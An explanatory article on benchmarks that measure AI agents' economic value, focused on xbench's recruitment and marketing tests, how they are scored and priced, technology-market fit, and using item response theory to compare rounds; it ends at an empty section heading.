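# Benchmarks that measure the economic value of AI agents, from xbench onward

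## What it means to measure an agent's economic value

AI researchers have long compared models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Economic-value benchmarks are a newer kind that measure how much paid professional work an AI system can do. They give AI systems jobs that people do for money, such as drafting a contract or editing a video, and score the results. Several report the result in dollars. Early examples, all from 2025, include xbench, from the venture capital firm HSG; GDPval, from the AI company OpenAI; and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

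Most of these benchmarks test agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task, whereas a chatbot gives one reply to a question. The agent might open files, search the web or run code, and it uses the result of each step in the next. In their survey of the field, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) counted a benchmark as agentic only if the system repeatedly observed and acted within an interactive environment, such as a web browser or a desktop. The deliverable is what the agent hands over at the end, such as a spreadsheet, a contract or a video.

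A model cannot do any of this without software that connects it to its tools, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. A poor harness can therefore make a good model look bad. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a harness for the Remote Labor Index that ran on a Linux desktop. Photoshop does not run on Linux, so the models had to do design work with weaker programs.

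### Testing a skill and testing paid work

A capability test isolates a skill. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported bug from a popular open-source Python project and then runs the project's own tests. The agent succeeds if the failing tests now pass and nothing else has broken. Capability tests differ from tests of economic value in what their builders wanted to measure, but their tasks can still be useful, since programmers are paid to fix bugs. A score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show what each fix would have cost or how much of a programmer's week goes to such fixes.

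*xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) contrasts capability tests with what it calls profession-aligned tests. Capability tests use tasks that existing models fail, chosen to be as varied as possible, and often run in simulated environments so that anyone can repeat them. Profession-aligned tests use commercially valuable tasks from experts' current business and try to tie the score to something the business cares about. These tests are harder to control, because live websites change from month to month and recruiters may disagree about a list of candidates, which has no clear pass or fail as a software test does.

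### Why builders changed course in 2025

One reason was that models were mastering the older tests. HSG's *Introducing xbench* reports that the firm's staff began writing private test questions in March 2023, and that the leading models' scores rose from 20–30% to 90–100% within 18 months. In October 2024 the staff replaced the questions that models had mastered with harder ones, which lasted about six months. While preparing a third set in March 2025, they asked whether an AI system's economic value had much to do with its ability to solve extremely difficult problems.

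Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied the same process across 60 widely used text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score observed. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical error in that gap, and saturation counts as "high" once the gap falls to about 0.6 of the error. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count depends on how they calculated the error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which makes models look more alike. With the true sizes, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same band on the five-band scale from "very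 low" to "very high".

Even a test that models had not yet mastered did not show a buyer which work to give them. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they built *Remote Labor Index* because models had progressed rapidly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it remained unclear what that progress meant for economic value or automation. Economists had other evidence, such as adoption rates and growth figures, but it arrives late. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They proposed directly measuring what models can do, before they are widely used.

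*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks, calls the shortage of economically meaningful deployment in many professions "largely an evaluation problem", arguing that developers lack tests on real and valuable workflows. This probably overstates what tests can do. Electricity and computers were delayed partly because regulation, habits and procedures had to change first, and a better benchmark would not have changed them.

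### The five steps, followed through one credit memo

Economic-value benchmarks share five steps: choosing the work, obtaining tasks from professionals, marking the output, attaching a price, and generalising from the priced tasks to a claim about productivity. Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a loan. A credit analyst, who costs the bank $50 an hour, spends four hours on the bakery's accounts and writes a memo advising the loan committee whether to lend.

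Many benchmark builders start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, when choosing which work to test. It holds more than 900 occupation profiles and over 19,000 task statements. Patwardhan and colleagues used it to pick digital occupations with large total wages, while *JobBench* (2026) covers duties that workers said they would prefer AI to automate, according to a survey of over 1,500 people. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto O*NET and found that the tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Convenience can skew the choice towards this field because its answers are easy to check.

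Writing the credit memo clearly fits O*NET's *Credit Analysts* occupation, whose duties include preparing reports on the risk of a loan and submitting credit analyses to loan committees. The builder therefore asks an experienced analyst for a task consisting of a written request, the necessary files (here the bakery's accounts and the bank's lending rules) and the analyst's own finished memo as a standard of comparison. The task tends to be tidier than the job because the analyst supplies every necessary paper, whereas at work a good part of the four hours may be spent getting last year's accounts from the bakery's owner.

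The agent now receives the request and the files, and produces its own memo. One way to mark it is with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a deliverable. The builder and the analyst might draw up this one:

| Criterion | Weight | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Works out how comfortably earnings cover the repayments | 30 | 30 |
| Notices that one supermarket buys 40% of the bakery's bread | 25 | 0 |
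| Gives a recommendation that follows from the figures | 25 | 25 |
| Proposes conditions for the loan | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps to the bank's format | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The memo passes if the pass mark is 70 and fails if it is 80. A loan committee might send it back for the missing supermarket alone, whatever the total. Mazeika and colleagues had this problem in early trials, especially with design work. A deliverable could meet the items on a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, so they dropped rubrics and had people judge each project as a whole.

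The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. LLM judges are fast and cheap enough to grade thousands of deliverables, but Anthropic warns that their verdicts can vary between runs and that developers need to calibrate them against human graders. People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can match them. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

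The benchmark then combines the marks for single tasks into a score for the agent. One such score is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's output reaches a fixed threshold. If the benchmark contains ten loan applications and the agent's memos reach the pass mark on six, its pass rate is 60%. Alternatively, graders might compare the agent's memo with the analyst's, side by side and without labels, and choose the better one. The agent's win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer its memo. If they prefer the agent's memo three times, the analyst's five times and call two ties, the win rate is 30%, or 50% with ties included. Counting ties can greatly change the gap between two agents. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported GDPval results for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 60% and 50% on wins alone but 74% and 71% with ties included.

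The two measures can also give different results, since a memo can reach the pass mark and be good enough for the committee but still lose to a better one. Neither measures how consistent the agent is, and the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has about a 98% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of passing all three. A bank that sends every memo to the committee needs the chance of passing every time to be high.

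Most builders then price the task at replacement cost, which is what it would cost to have a human do it. They multiply hours by a wage, so four hours at $50 makes $200. Others use a price that somebody actually paid, such as a client's payment on a freelance site. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office-software tasks, gives each task both an estimate of human working time and an approximate price. Builders choose which wage to use, and that choice changes the result even when the agent's work is the same. At the 2024 US median wage for credit analysts, $38.93 an hour according to O*NET, the memo is worth $155.72 instead of $200.

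The last step is to infer productivity from results on the priced tasks, which readers often do even where the benchmark's builders did not. An agent that passes six in ten memo-writing tasks has not shown that it can do 60% of a credit analyst's job, because analysts also settle customers' complaints and chase late payments, which the benchmark doesn't test. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but they argue that even very high scores would not mean that agents could automate whole digital professions, since the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

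More basically, a benchmark may not measure what it is named for. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by comparing how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", should rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. Among capability tests, however, rankings often agreed about as well across labels as within them. The study excluded tests that take several steps or need human graders, which rules out most economic-value benchmarks, so it is not direct evidence against them. But it is a reason to run the same check before treating a "productivity" score as more than a measure of general ability.

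### What "the agent earned $200" means

The agent's memo passed and the builder had priced the task at $200, so a headline writer might report that the agent earned $200. Benchmark builders also use this language. In the title of their 2025 paper on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, Miserendino and colleagues asked whether language models could "earn $1 million". Mazeika and colleagues report "dollars earned", which they define as the combined value of the projects an agent completes successfully, with each project valued at the cost of the human deliverable.

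In the bakery case, saying that the agent "earned" $200 means only that its output passed a test on work that would have cost $200 if a person had done it. No one has paid the agent, the bank has not made a loan based on the memo, and it still employs the analyst for the same hours. If the pass mark had been 80, the same memo would have "earned" nothing.

Ranking agents by the sum of such amounts can give a different order from ranking them by pass rate. In a benchmark with nine $200 memos and one $2,000 restructuring plan, an agent that passes only the memos has a pass rate of 90% and earns $1,800, while an agent that passes only the plan has a pass rate of 10% and earns $2,000. Real sets of projects can also include a few that cost much more than the rest. In the Remote Labor Index, the average project cost $632.60 and the median $200.

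Replacement cost is also only one meaning of value, and it leaves out what the bank would spend to use the memo. Someone has to check it before it goes to the committee, and one hour of checking at $50 takes up a quarter of the $200. The experts who graded models' work for Patwardhan and colleagues needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable, for tasks that would have taken a professional 404 minutes. Benchmarks usually run the agent without such a reviewer. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argues for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve the task jointly. That would be closer to how people use AI at work now, which is still mostly for part of a task, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

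## xbench: recruitment and marketing tasks taken from working firms

HSG, also known as HongShan and formerly as Sequoia China, invests in technology, healthcare and consumer companies. According to HSG's *About Us*, it managed more than $61 billion in April 2026 and had backed more than 1,700 companies since 2005. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, its staff began testing AI models every month and briefing colleagues on the results. Their first private question set, in 2023, included questions as simple as "What is the square root of a banana?" After models had mastered two such sets, they redesigned the test to include tasks from paid work and opened it to the public. TMTPost's *Sequoia China Launches xBench, a New AI Benchmarking Tool* (2025) reported the launch on 26 May.

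xbench has two tracks. AGI Tracking (the letters stand for artificial general intelligence) tests single abilities with deliberately hard questions. It began with ScienceQA, a set of graduate-level academic questions, and DeepSearch, which requires long searches of the Chinese internet. The Profession-Aligned track tests paid work, and it began with recruitment and marketing. HSG uses results on the AGI track to decide which professions to test. In HSG's *Real-World Benchmarks for AI Agents*, the staff explain that rising DeepSearch scores made two kinds of work look increasingly achievable: screening résumés for suitable candidates, and finding and evaluating influencers. They then built the recruitment and marketing tests.

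HSG has a financial interest in the field it ranks, although it calls itself an "independent third party". An August 2025 table in *xbench evals*, the project's results page, places search agents from Manus and MiniMax, two start-ups HSG has funded, joint third on DeepSearch. HSG also offers to test developers' products and lets the developers decide whether to disclose the results, so poor scores may never be published. The conflict of interest is less direct in the May 2025 recruitment and marketing results, because they include no products from either start-up.

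### How HSG chose the professions

Chen and colleagues treat the productivity value of an agent as a product of three factors:

value = technical maturity × value of one task × demand for such tasks

Chen and colleagues don't give maturity a unit, but we can read it as the share of tasks that agents do acceptably. Suppose one candidate search is worth $100, employers need a million of them a year, and agents do 30% of them acceptably. The agents' value is then $30 million a year. A benchmark can measure only the 30%. The value of a search and the number needed have to come from other sources, and Chen and colleagues use market size to decide which professions to test.

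The formula gives agents the highest value where the technology is fully mature, but Chen and colleagues prefer professions of intermediate maturity. Competition makes it hard for a new product to enter professions where agents already do well, and nobody can bring a product to market where agents do badly. This is a sensible rule for choosing companies to fund, but a weaker guide to how much of the economy's work AI can do, because it leaves out work that agents have already mastered.

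Recruitment and marketing both involve a lot of searching and reading, which suited the research agents of 2025. Chen and colleagues value the global recruitment market at about $700 billion and online marketing at about $650 billion, but the segments they tested are much smaller. External recruitment, in which a company pays an outside firm to find staff, came to about $11.9 billion in 2024, or 1.7% of the recruitment figure. Influencer marketing, in which brands pay people with large online followings to promote products, is about $35 billion, or 5% of the marketing figure. Most of the $650 billion is performance advertising, in which advertisers pay for results such as clicks, and xbench doesn't test it.

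### What the sorting removes

To find testable work in each profession, Chen and colleagues asked practitioners how they divide their week and which duties matter most. They then sorted the duties by whether AI could already do them and whether anyone could score the results. The table shows how they classified some of these duties.

| | AI can do it | AI cannot yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| The result can be scored | Résumé screening, public talent search, influencer search, video review | Working out a company's internal structure |
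| The result cannot be scored | Cold calls, career guidance, advertising copy, video production, monitoring a campaign's effect | Interviews, price negotiation, business talks with clients |

The full lists contain 22 kinds of work, ten in recruitment and twelve in influencer marketing. Twelve of the 22 pass both questions, and the first tests drew on only four of those: identifying where suitable candidates work, completing a candidate's history, searching for people, and searching for influencers.

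Much of the work that the tests leave out is done by senior people. Chen and colleagues report that recruiters spend more than half their time gathering information, but they also call communication a critical skill for senior recruiters. HSG notes that senior recruiters spend much of their time on long-term relationships, pay negotiations and getting candidates to accept offers. An agent could therefore score 100 on the recruitment test without persuading anyone to change jobs. The marketing test similarly ends with a list of names, before anyone has agreed a price or made a video.

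Chen and colleagues left out communication because they had no automatic way to test it, and some results take a long time to appear. These problems limit quick scoring, but slower methods can overcome them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that randomly assigned job applications to an AI voice interviewer or a human one. The AI interviews raised the rate of job offers by 12%, and the numbers who started work and who stayed at least a month by 18%. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. The experiment covered one provider and one family of service jobs, so it provides little evidence about interviewing for executive posts, but it did measure the results of work that xbench's table classes as "cannot do, cannot score".

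### Fifty headhunting tasks

For the recruitment test, professional headhunters supplied 50 cases from their own business. Chen and colleagues confirmed that public information was enough to solve every case. They describe a mix of three task types:

- **Company Mapping (22 tasks).** The agent reads a job description and names the companies, teams or schools where a headhunter should look for candidates.
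- **Info-to-People (15 tasks).** The agent works from a description to a name. One task asks for people who have led a company in a certain industry in mainland China, where the company must do its own research in the country. The agent isn't told how many people fit.
- **People-to-Info (13 tasks).** The agent receives a person's name and part of their career, and has to find the rest. In one example it knows a software developer's employers and dates, and an LLM judge checks whether its profile also covers his achievements at one company, his main projects at another, and his overall expertise.

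The tasks are fairly small. A human expert needs less than 20 minutes for 28% of them and more than 40 minutes for 38%. When HSG introduced the benchmark, its example of recruitment work was a search for a lead AI engineer that would take a senior headhunter and a technical researcher over a week. The search included scoring each candidate's technical fit and drafting an email to each one.

In one Company Mapping task, the role to fill is a specialist who will recruit influencers to promote an AI product for fans of animation, comics and games. The job requires three years' experience, a record of successful campaigns and a feel for fan culture. The headhunter's answer lists 11 targets: two short-video platforms, two e-commerce platforms, the growth teams of two social networks, three firms that manage influencers, and two people at marketing agencies. The published version replaces their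 names with letters.

The LLM judge counts the agent's suggestions and cuts the list if it is longer than the headhunter's. It then checks how many of the headhunter's targets the agent found and whether the agent invented anything. Its mark runs from 1 to 5, and Chen and colleagues convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Share of the headhunter's answer found | Judge's mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
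| 100% | 5 | 100 |
| 95% | 4 | 75 |
| 85% | 3 | 50 |
| 50% | 2 | 25 |
| No real match | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent finds 10 of the 11 targets and invents nothing. It has covered 91% of the answer, which is above the level for a 3 but below the level for a 4, so on a strict reading it scores 50. Finding the last agency contact would have raised its score to 100. The judge may also consider the general quality of the information, but it is instructed to be as strict as possible.

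The agent may also lose marks for naming a suitable company that the headhunter didn't think of, because that company takes a place on the shortened list but matches nothing in the headhunter's answer. The headhunters tried to make their answers complete, but Zhao and Wei point out that nobody can list every suitable person in an open labour market. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a set of 119 queries that also covers recruiting and influencer search, doesn't need a complete list. It breaks each query into criteria and searches the web to check whether each person an agent returns meets them. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators, at a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84.

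Marking in the Info-to-People tasks slightly rewards honesty. An agent that admits it found nobody can get a 2, while one that gives a wrong name with a lot of invented detail gets a 1. For a headhunter the difference is probably larger than 25 points, because an invented candidate wastes time.

### Fifty advertising briefs

The marketing test uses 50 briefs from the files of marketing companies. For each brief, the files show which influencers the company's staff proposed and which the client chose. Clients usually chose between two and 30. Chen and colleagues built a system that collects the profile, recent video performance, audience and past brand work of each of the 836 influencers in their pool.

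One brief comes from an electronics brand launching an air fryer with two baskets. The brand has $50,000 to spend in North America, with 40% for YouTube and 30% each for TikTok and Instagram, and it wants 15 influencers who cover healthy food, kitchen technology or air fryer buying advice. The agent searches the platforms and returns 15 names with links.

No single list of influencers is correct, so a language model writes the rubric. It first summarises each influencer the client chose and the likely reasons for the choice, then combines the summaries into a description of an ideal influencer. It also divides the brief into necessary and flexible conditions, each with a weight from 1 to 10. For the air fryer, it might require an audience in North America and treat experience with kitchen gadgets as flexible. The LLM judge then compares each influencer the agent suggested with the ideal,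 one at a time. It gives a mark from 1 to 5 on every element, an overall mark from 1 to 5, and a yes or no on whether the client should select the influencer.

Suppose the judge gives six of the 15 influencers an overall 4, another six a 3, and the last three a 2. The average of 3.2 converts to 55 on the scale from 0 to 100. If the judge selects only the six with a 4, the selection rate is 40%. Chen and colleagues call the task score an estimated "re-selection rate", which sounds like the 40%, but they don't publish the formula that turns the marks for individual influencers into that score, so the same list could score 55 or 40.

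Marking influencers one at a time also fails to test how well they work as a group. The air fryer brand asked for the best use of its budget, about $3,300 per influencer. An agent could name 15 well-suited people who together charge three times the budget, or 15 who all reach the same audience, and the judge would have no reason to mark it down.

Another weakness of using the ideal influencer as a standard is that clients chose from lists that marketing staff had drawn up, so the rubric reflects the staff's habits as well as the clients' wishes. An agent that found a better kind of influencer than the staff had proposed might score badly.

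### The May 2025 results

Chen and colleagues tested ten products through their web interfaces in May 2025, with internet search switched on. OpenAI's o3 came first in both recruitment and marketing. The researchers left DeepSeek R1 out of the marketing results because it couldn't reach sources such as YouTube. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the scores are out of date.

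| Agent | Recruitment | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.5 | 50.8 |
| Perplexity-Search | 64.4 | 34.4 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 61.4 | 47.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 61.4 | 43.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.6 | 45.3 |
| Perplexity-Research | 59.1 | 40.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 57.3 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.3 | – |
| Grok3-Search | 47.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9 | 32.0 |

o3's lead in recruitment is large, but the products behind it are close together. If all 50 tasks count equally, changing one mark by one step on one task moves an agent's average by half a point. Two such changes would lift Gemini-2.5-Flash from fifth place to third. Chen and colleagues publish no margins of error.

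Perplexity's quick search surprisingly beat its slower research mode in recruitment. The xbench paper suggests that longer research may produce more invented information. In marketing, however, the research mode won by almost six points. The explanation might still hold for facts about people's careers, but these two results aren't enough to establish it.

A larger problem is that Gemini-2.5-Flash graded every answer, including its own and those of Gemini-2.5-Pro, from the same developer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores. They still conclude that size doesn't guarantee an advantage, because it performed about as well as the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, but bias in Gemini-2.5-Flash's grading towards its own answers could produce the same pattern.

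Comparing the judge with human experts would help, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues promised to do so later. The xbench team made such a comparison for *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, and the judge agreed with people 80.1% of the time. Because the tasks and scoring were different, this doesn't show that the 2025 results are reliable.

The marketing table also contains arithmetic that can't be right. Chen and colleagues give each agent an average and a score for each of three kinds of client:

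| Agent | Average | E-commerce | App | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 46.0 | 52.5 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 47.6 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 43.5 |
| Grok3-Search | 46.5 | 45.3 | 52.2 | 47.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45.9 | 45.8 | 40.1 | 45.4 |

An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, however one weights the scores. But Claude-3.7-Sonnet's average is 47.6, and its best category score is 46.9. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average also exceeds its best category score, by 0.1 points.

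The published averages also don't match the reported weights. Chen and colleagues report that 68% of the briefs came from app companies and 16% each from games and e-commerce. With those weights, the category scores would put Grok3-Search first with about 50.3, ahead of o3 with about 47.8. If the 68% belongs to e-commerce instead, o3 comes first with 50.2, and seven of the nine averages move closer to the published ones. The app and e-commerce labels may have been swapped, but that wouldn't explain the rows for Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

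The recruitment averages don't match the description of that test either. With 22 Company Mapping tasks out of 50, o3 should have averaged 82.0 instead of the published 78.5. In nine of the ten rows, the published averages fit a test with 14 Company Mapping, 15 People-to-Info and 21 Info-to-People tasks. o3 leads recruitment with either mix. These errors are a reason not to rely on small differences between agents, though they don't show that the underlying marks are wrong.

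### Technology-market fit

An agent with a high score may still cost more than buyers will pay. Chen and colleagues therefore propose to look for technology-market fit (TMF), the point at which an agent's work is good enough and cheap enough for a market to buy it.

They explain TMF with a graph of performance (vertical axis) against cost (horizontal axis). One curve shows the lowest performance that buyers would accept at each cost. Buyers would also accept anything above and to the left of this curve, because the work is better or cheaper. A second curve shows the best performance that existing agents reach at each cost. Agents can also deliver anything below and to the right of this curve, since an agent that scores 70 for $1 can deliver 60 for $2. An agent has reached TMF when the two regions overlap.

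Suppose a headhunter costs $60 an hour and needs half an hour to map companies for a job. The firm won't pay an agent more than $30 for this, and it won't accept a score below 75. If the best agents score 65 for $20 and need $80 to reach 75, the regions don't overlap. If a new agent then scores 80 for $5, the regions overlap, and the firm could save up to $25 on each map. If the headhunter has to spend twenty minutes checking the result, that costs $20 and reduces the saving to $5.

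Chen and colleagues say that the area of the overlap represents the value an agent creates per task. The area illustrates the idea but can't be used to calculate that value in money unless someone decides what a test point is worth, because one side is measured in dollars and the other in points. In the example, the $25 saving is the horizontal distance between what the firm would pay and what the agent costs.

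Chen and colleagues expect each profession to pass through three stages. At first the regions don't overlap, and agents have little effect on people's work. Next, as AI improves and computing power and data increase, agents take over repetitive tasks and work of moderate quality while people keep the difficult parts. In the last stage, experts stop producing most of the work themselves and instead build the tests and training for specialised agents. Only the step from the first stage to the second follows from the graph. The last stage is a forecast about what experts will choose to do, and it gives professional benchmarks like xbench a central role.

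Because of TMF, HSG also intends to give each task a target for performance and cost, and to stop making the task harder once an agent meets it. Builders of capability tests, by contrast, usually look for harder questions when models succeed. HSG also plans to keep collecting new tasks as business changes, which will make scores from different dates hard to compare.

### Whether the scores track value

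Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that the framework creates metrics that "strongly correlate with productivity value". They publish only the agents' scores, but to show this correlation they would also need a separate measure of value for each of several agents, such as hours saved, fees earned or the price customers pay.

The xbench team plans to price the tasks at replacement cost, using experts' working times and salaries. The published paper gives the times in broad bands, but no salaries or task prices. If every task took only the shortest time in its band, the recruitment test would represent 19 hours of human work and the marketing test 38 hours, worth $950 and $1,900 at an assumed $50 an hour. The true figures are higher, perhaps much higher, because the top bands have no upper limit. Members of the xbench team later joined Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in building $OneMillion-Bench,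 which prices each task.

Chen and colleagues also do not publish cost curves for recruitment or marketing. Their TMF graphs are sketches that use no data from any agent. HSG has published costs for its other track, in the August 2025 DeepSearch table, which lists about $0.10 to $1.10 per task for several agents with similar accuracy. A similar table for recruitment would supply half of the TMF graph, but the headhunting firms would have to supply the other half, which shows what buyers would accept.

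Chen and colleagues suggest that a client would be more likely to select the agent's suggestions if they matched the ideal influencer better, but they didn't show the suggestions to any clients, which would have been the most direct test. They could also have run an easier check using the marketing companies' files, which include influencers whom the staff proposed and the client rejected. They could have withheld some of a client's decisions, written the rubric from the rest, and checked whether the judge's marks separated the influencers the client had picked from those the client had rejected. If they didn't, the judge's marks for new influencers would mean little.

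The xbench recruitment test has no equivalent link to interviews and hires. In a student project at Stanford, Sood built RecruitBench from records of which candidates went on to an interview, so that a model's judgements can be compared with real outcomes. RecruitBench is also limited, because recruiters had already selected the candidates and the records show interviews rather than hires. Zhao and Wei add that saving a recruiter's time is an economic gain even if it doesn't lead to better or lawful hiring. In their assessment, the xbench test establishes which recruitment tasks it covers and how the first agents performed on them.

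## Why xbench scores from different dates are hard to compare

When HSG assesses a start-up, it likes to look at the founders' growth curve, and it wanted a similar record of how fast each AI product improves. HSG explains that its private question sets couldn't provide one because each change of questions interrupted the record. By then, new models had usually replaced the old ones, so nobody could compare a single model's scores at two dates.

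Fixed questions would make scores from different dates comparable, but developers may train on published questions, and an agent with web access may find the answers during the test. *xbench evals* therefore encrypts its question files to hide them from search engines, and HSG planned to replace the questions regularly. Professional tasks also go out of date. For example, an influencer who suited a brief in May may have stopped posting by October.

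The agents change too. Developers update their products and withdraw old versions, so in October HSG can't retest the version it tested in May. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a table of four test rounds and eight versions of three products, where some cells are empty because a version hadn't come out yet or had already gone offline. The live web also changes, so the same task becomes easier for the same agent when someone publishes a page that answers it.

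DeepSearch, xbench's test of long web searches, shows how misleading the raw scores can be. In May 2025 xAI's Grok-3 DeeperSearch scored over 50 on the first set of questions. In August the company's SuperGrok Expert scored over 40 on the second set, called DeepSearch-2510. Read as a single series, these scores suggest that xAI's search products got worse in three months. But the second set was harder. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper about training a small search agent, lists nine systems with scores on both sets, and all nine did worse on the second. Six of them are:

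| System | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.0 | 55.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.0 | 52.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 68.7 | 43.0 |
| Marco DeepResearch | 82.0 | 42.0 |

### Separating ability from difficulty

To compare rounds, Chen and colleagues propose item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that estimates the agents' ability and the tasks' difficulty together from a table of scores. It comes from educational testing, where students often take different exams, and it can work with a table that has gaps. The formula is:

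p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that an agent solves a task, θ (theta) is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the task's discrimination, which controls how quickly p rises with ability. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

Suppose a = 1 for every task. In May, an agent with ability 1 attempts tasks of difficulty 0 and solves 73% of them. In October, HSG introduces tasks of difficulty 2, and a new agent with ability 2 solves 50% of them. The best score has fallen by 23 points even though the new agent is better. The old agent would have solved only 27% of the October tasks.

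Tasks with a higher discrimination, a, have a steeper slope, so they separate agents sharply near their own difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. Chen and colleagues mistakenly write that the slope is gentler and that these tasks distinguish agents across a wider range of ability, and HSG repeats this on its website. Differentiating the formula gives a slope of a × p × (1 − p), which equals a/4 where θ = b and p is one half. For two agents with abilities −1 and 1 and a task of difficulty 0, the chances of success are 38% and 62% if a = 0.5, and 12% and 88% if a = 2.

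The formula is correct, so the mistake may not have affected any calculation. It would matter to someone choosing tasks, because a test made only of highly discriminating tasks of similar difficulty would distinguish between agents only within a narrow range of ability.

Applying IRT to the recruitment test would raise other problems. The formula describes tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, but the recruitment judge gives marks from 1 to 5, so xbench would need a version of the model for graded marks. Also, with only ten agents and 50 tasks, xbench would have to estimate ten abilities, 50 difficulties and 50 discriminations from 500 marks. Each task's difficulty and discrimination would depend on only ten marks. If all ten agents solve a task, the marks don't show how easy it was.

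### Why two rounds need something in common

Even with thousands of agents and tasks, IRT can't compare two rounds that have nothing in common. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, and adding the same constant c to both leaves that difference unchanged:

(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

If October's agents and tasks are all new, we can add 5 to every October ability and difficulty, or subtract 5, without changing the predicted scores. So we can't tell from the scores whether October's agents are much better than May's and its tasks much harder, or the reverse. We can still get an answer by assuming, for example, that the average agent has ability 0 in both rounds, but that rules out any growth in average ability between rounds, which is what HSG wants to measure.

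The rounds can be linked only if some agents or tasks appear unchanged in both. Suppose agent X solves 73% of the May tasks, which have difficulty 0, so its ability is 1. In October, X solves 50%, which puts the October tasks at difficulty 1. A new agent, Y, solves 73% of the October tasks, so its ability is 2.

This calculation fails if the developer quietly updated X over the summer. If X's ability rose from 1 to 2, its score of 50% would mean that the October tasks had difficulty 2, and Y's ability would be 3. The true gain from May's X to October's Y would be 2 points, but the calculation would show only 1.

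Repeating tasks is an equally unreliable way to link scores from different dates, because the live web changes. If HSG repeated some May tasks in October, and new web pages had lowered their difficulty by 1 in the meantime, every October agent would seem 1 point better than it was. Repeating tasks also brings back the risk of leaks. Even if HSG never publishes a task, a developer may be able to read it in its logs after HSG types it into the product's website.

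The DeepSearch scores show how much the choice of link can matter. If a = 1, the formula gives θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p)). With GLM-4.7 as the link, this is 0.94 on the first set and 0.09 on the second, which makes the second set harder by 0.85. An agent that scores 50% on the second set would then have scored about 70% on the first. That estimate changes to 54% with GPT-5 High as the link and 86% with Marco DeepResearch.

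Some of this disagreement is chance, since each set has only 100 questions, and some is probably because developers used different tools. Marco DeepResearch may also have suited the first set unusually well, because its developers used that set to compare versions of their training method. The GPT-5 row may combine scores from two products. Its 75.0 could come from ChatGPT-5-Pro, for which *xbench evals* lists a score of over 75 on the second set.

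A better link would be a fixed reference agent, built on an open-weight model, that HSG could run with the same harness in every round. Its score would also reflect changes in the web, because it would search on the same day as the other agents. The search engine it uses could still change, and HSG would have to introduce a stronger reference agent before the old one started failing nearly every task.

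Chen and colleagues applied IRT to results from OpenCompass, a public leaderboard of language models that has changed its questions every one to three months since February 2024. The raw scores ranked models within each round but didn't show progress between rounds. The abilities estimated with IRT rose over time. Google's Gemini models improved rapidly after October 2024, and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek made two jumps.

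This was an easier case than xbench's, because the data were language models' scores on a question bank, not agents' professional work on the live web. The rising curves are also weak evidence that the method works, since most people already expected newer models to be better. A harder test would be to hide some of the scores and check whether the estimates predicted them. Chen and colleagues did not apply IRT to recruitment or marketing, where they had only one round of results.

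### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

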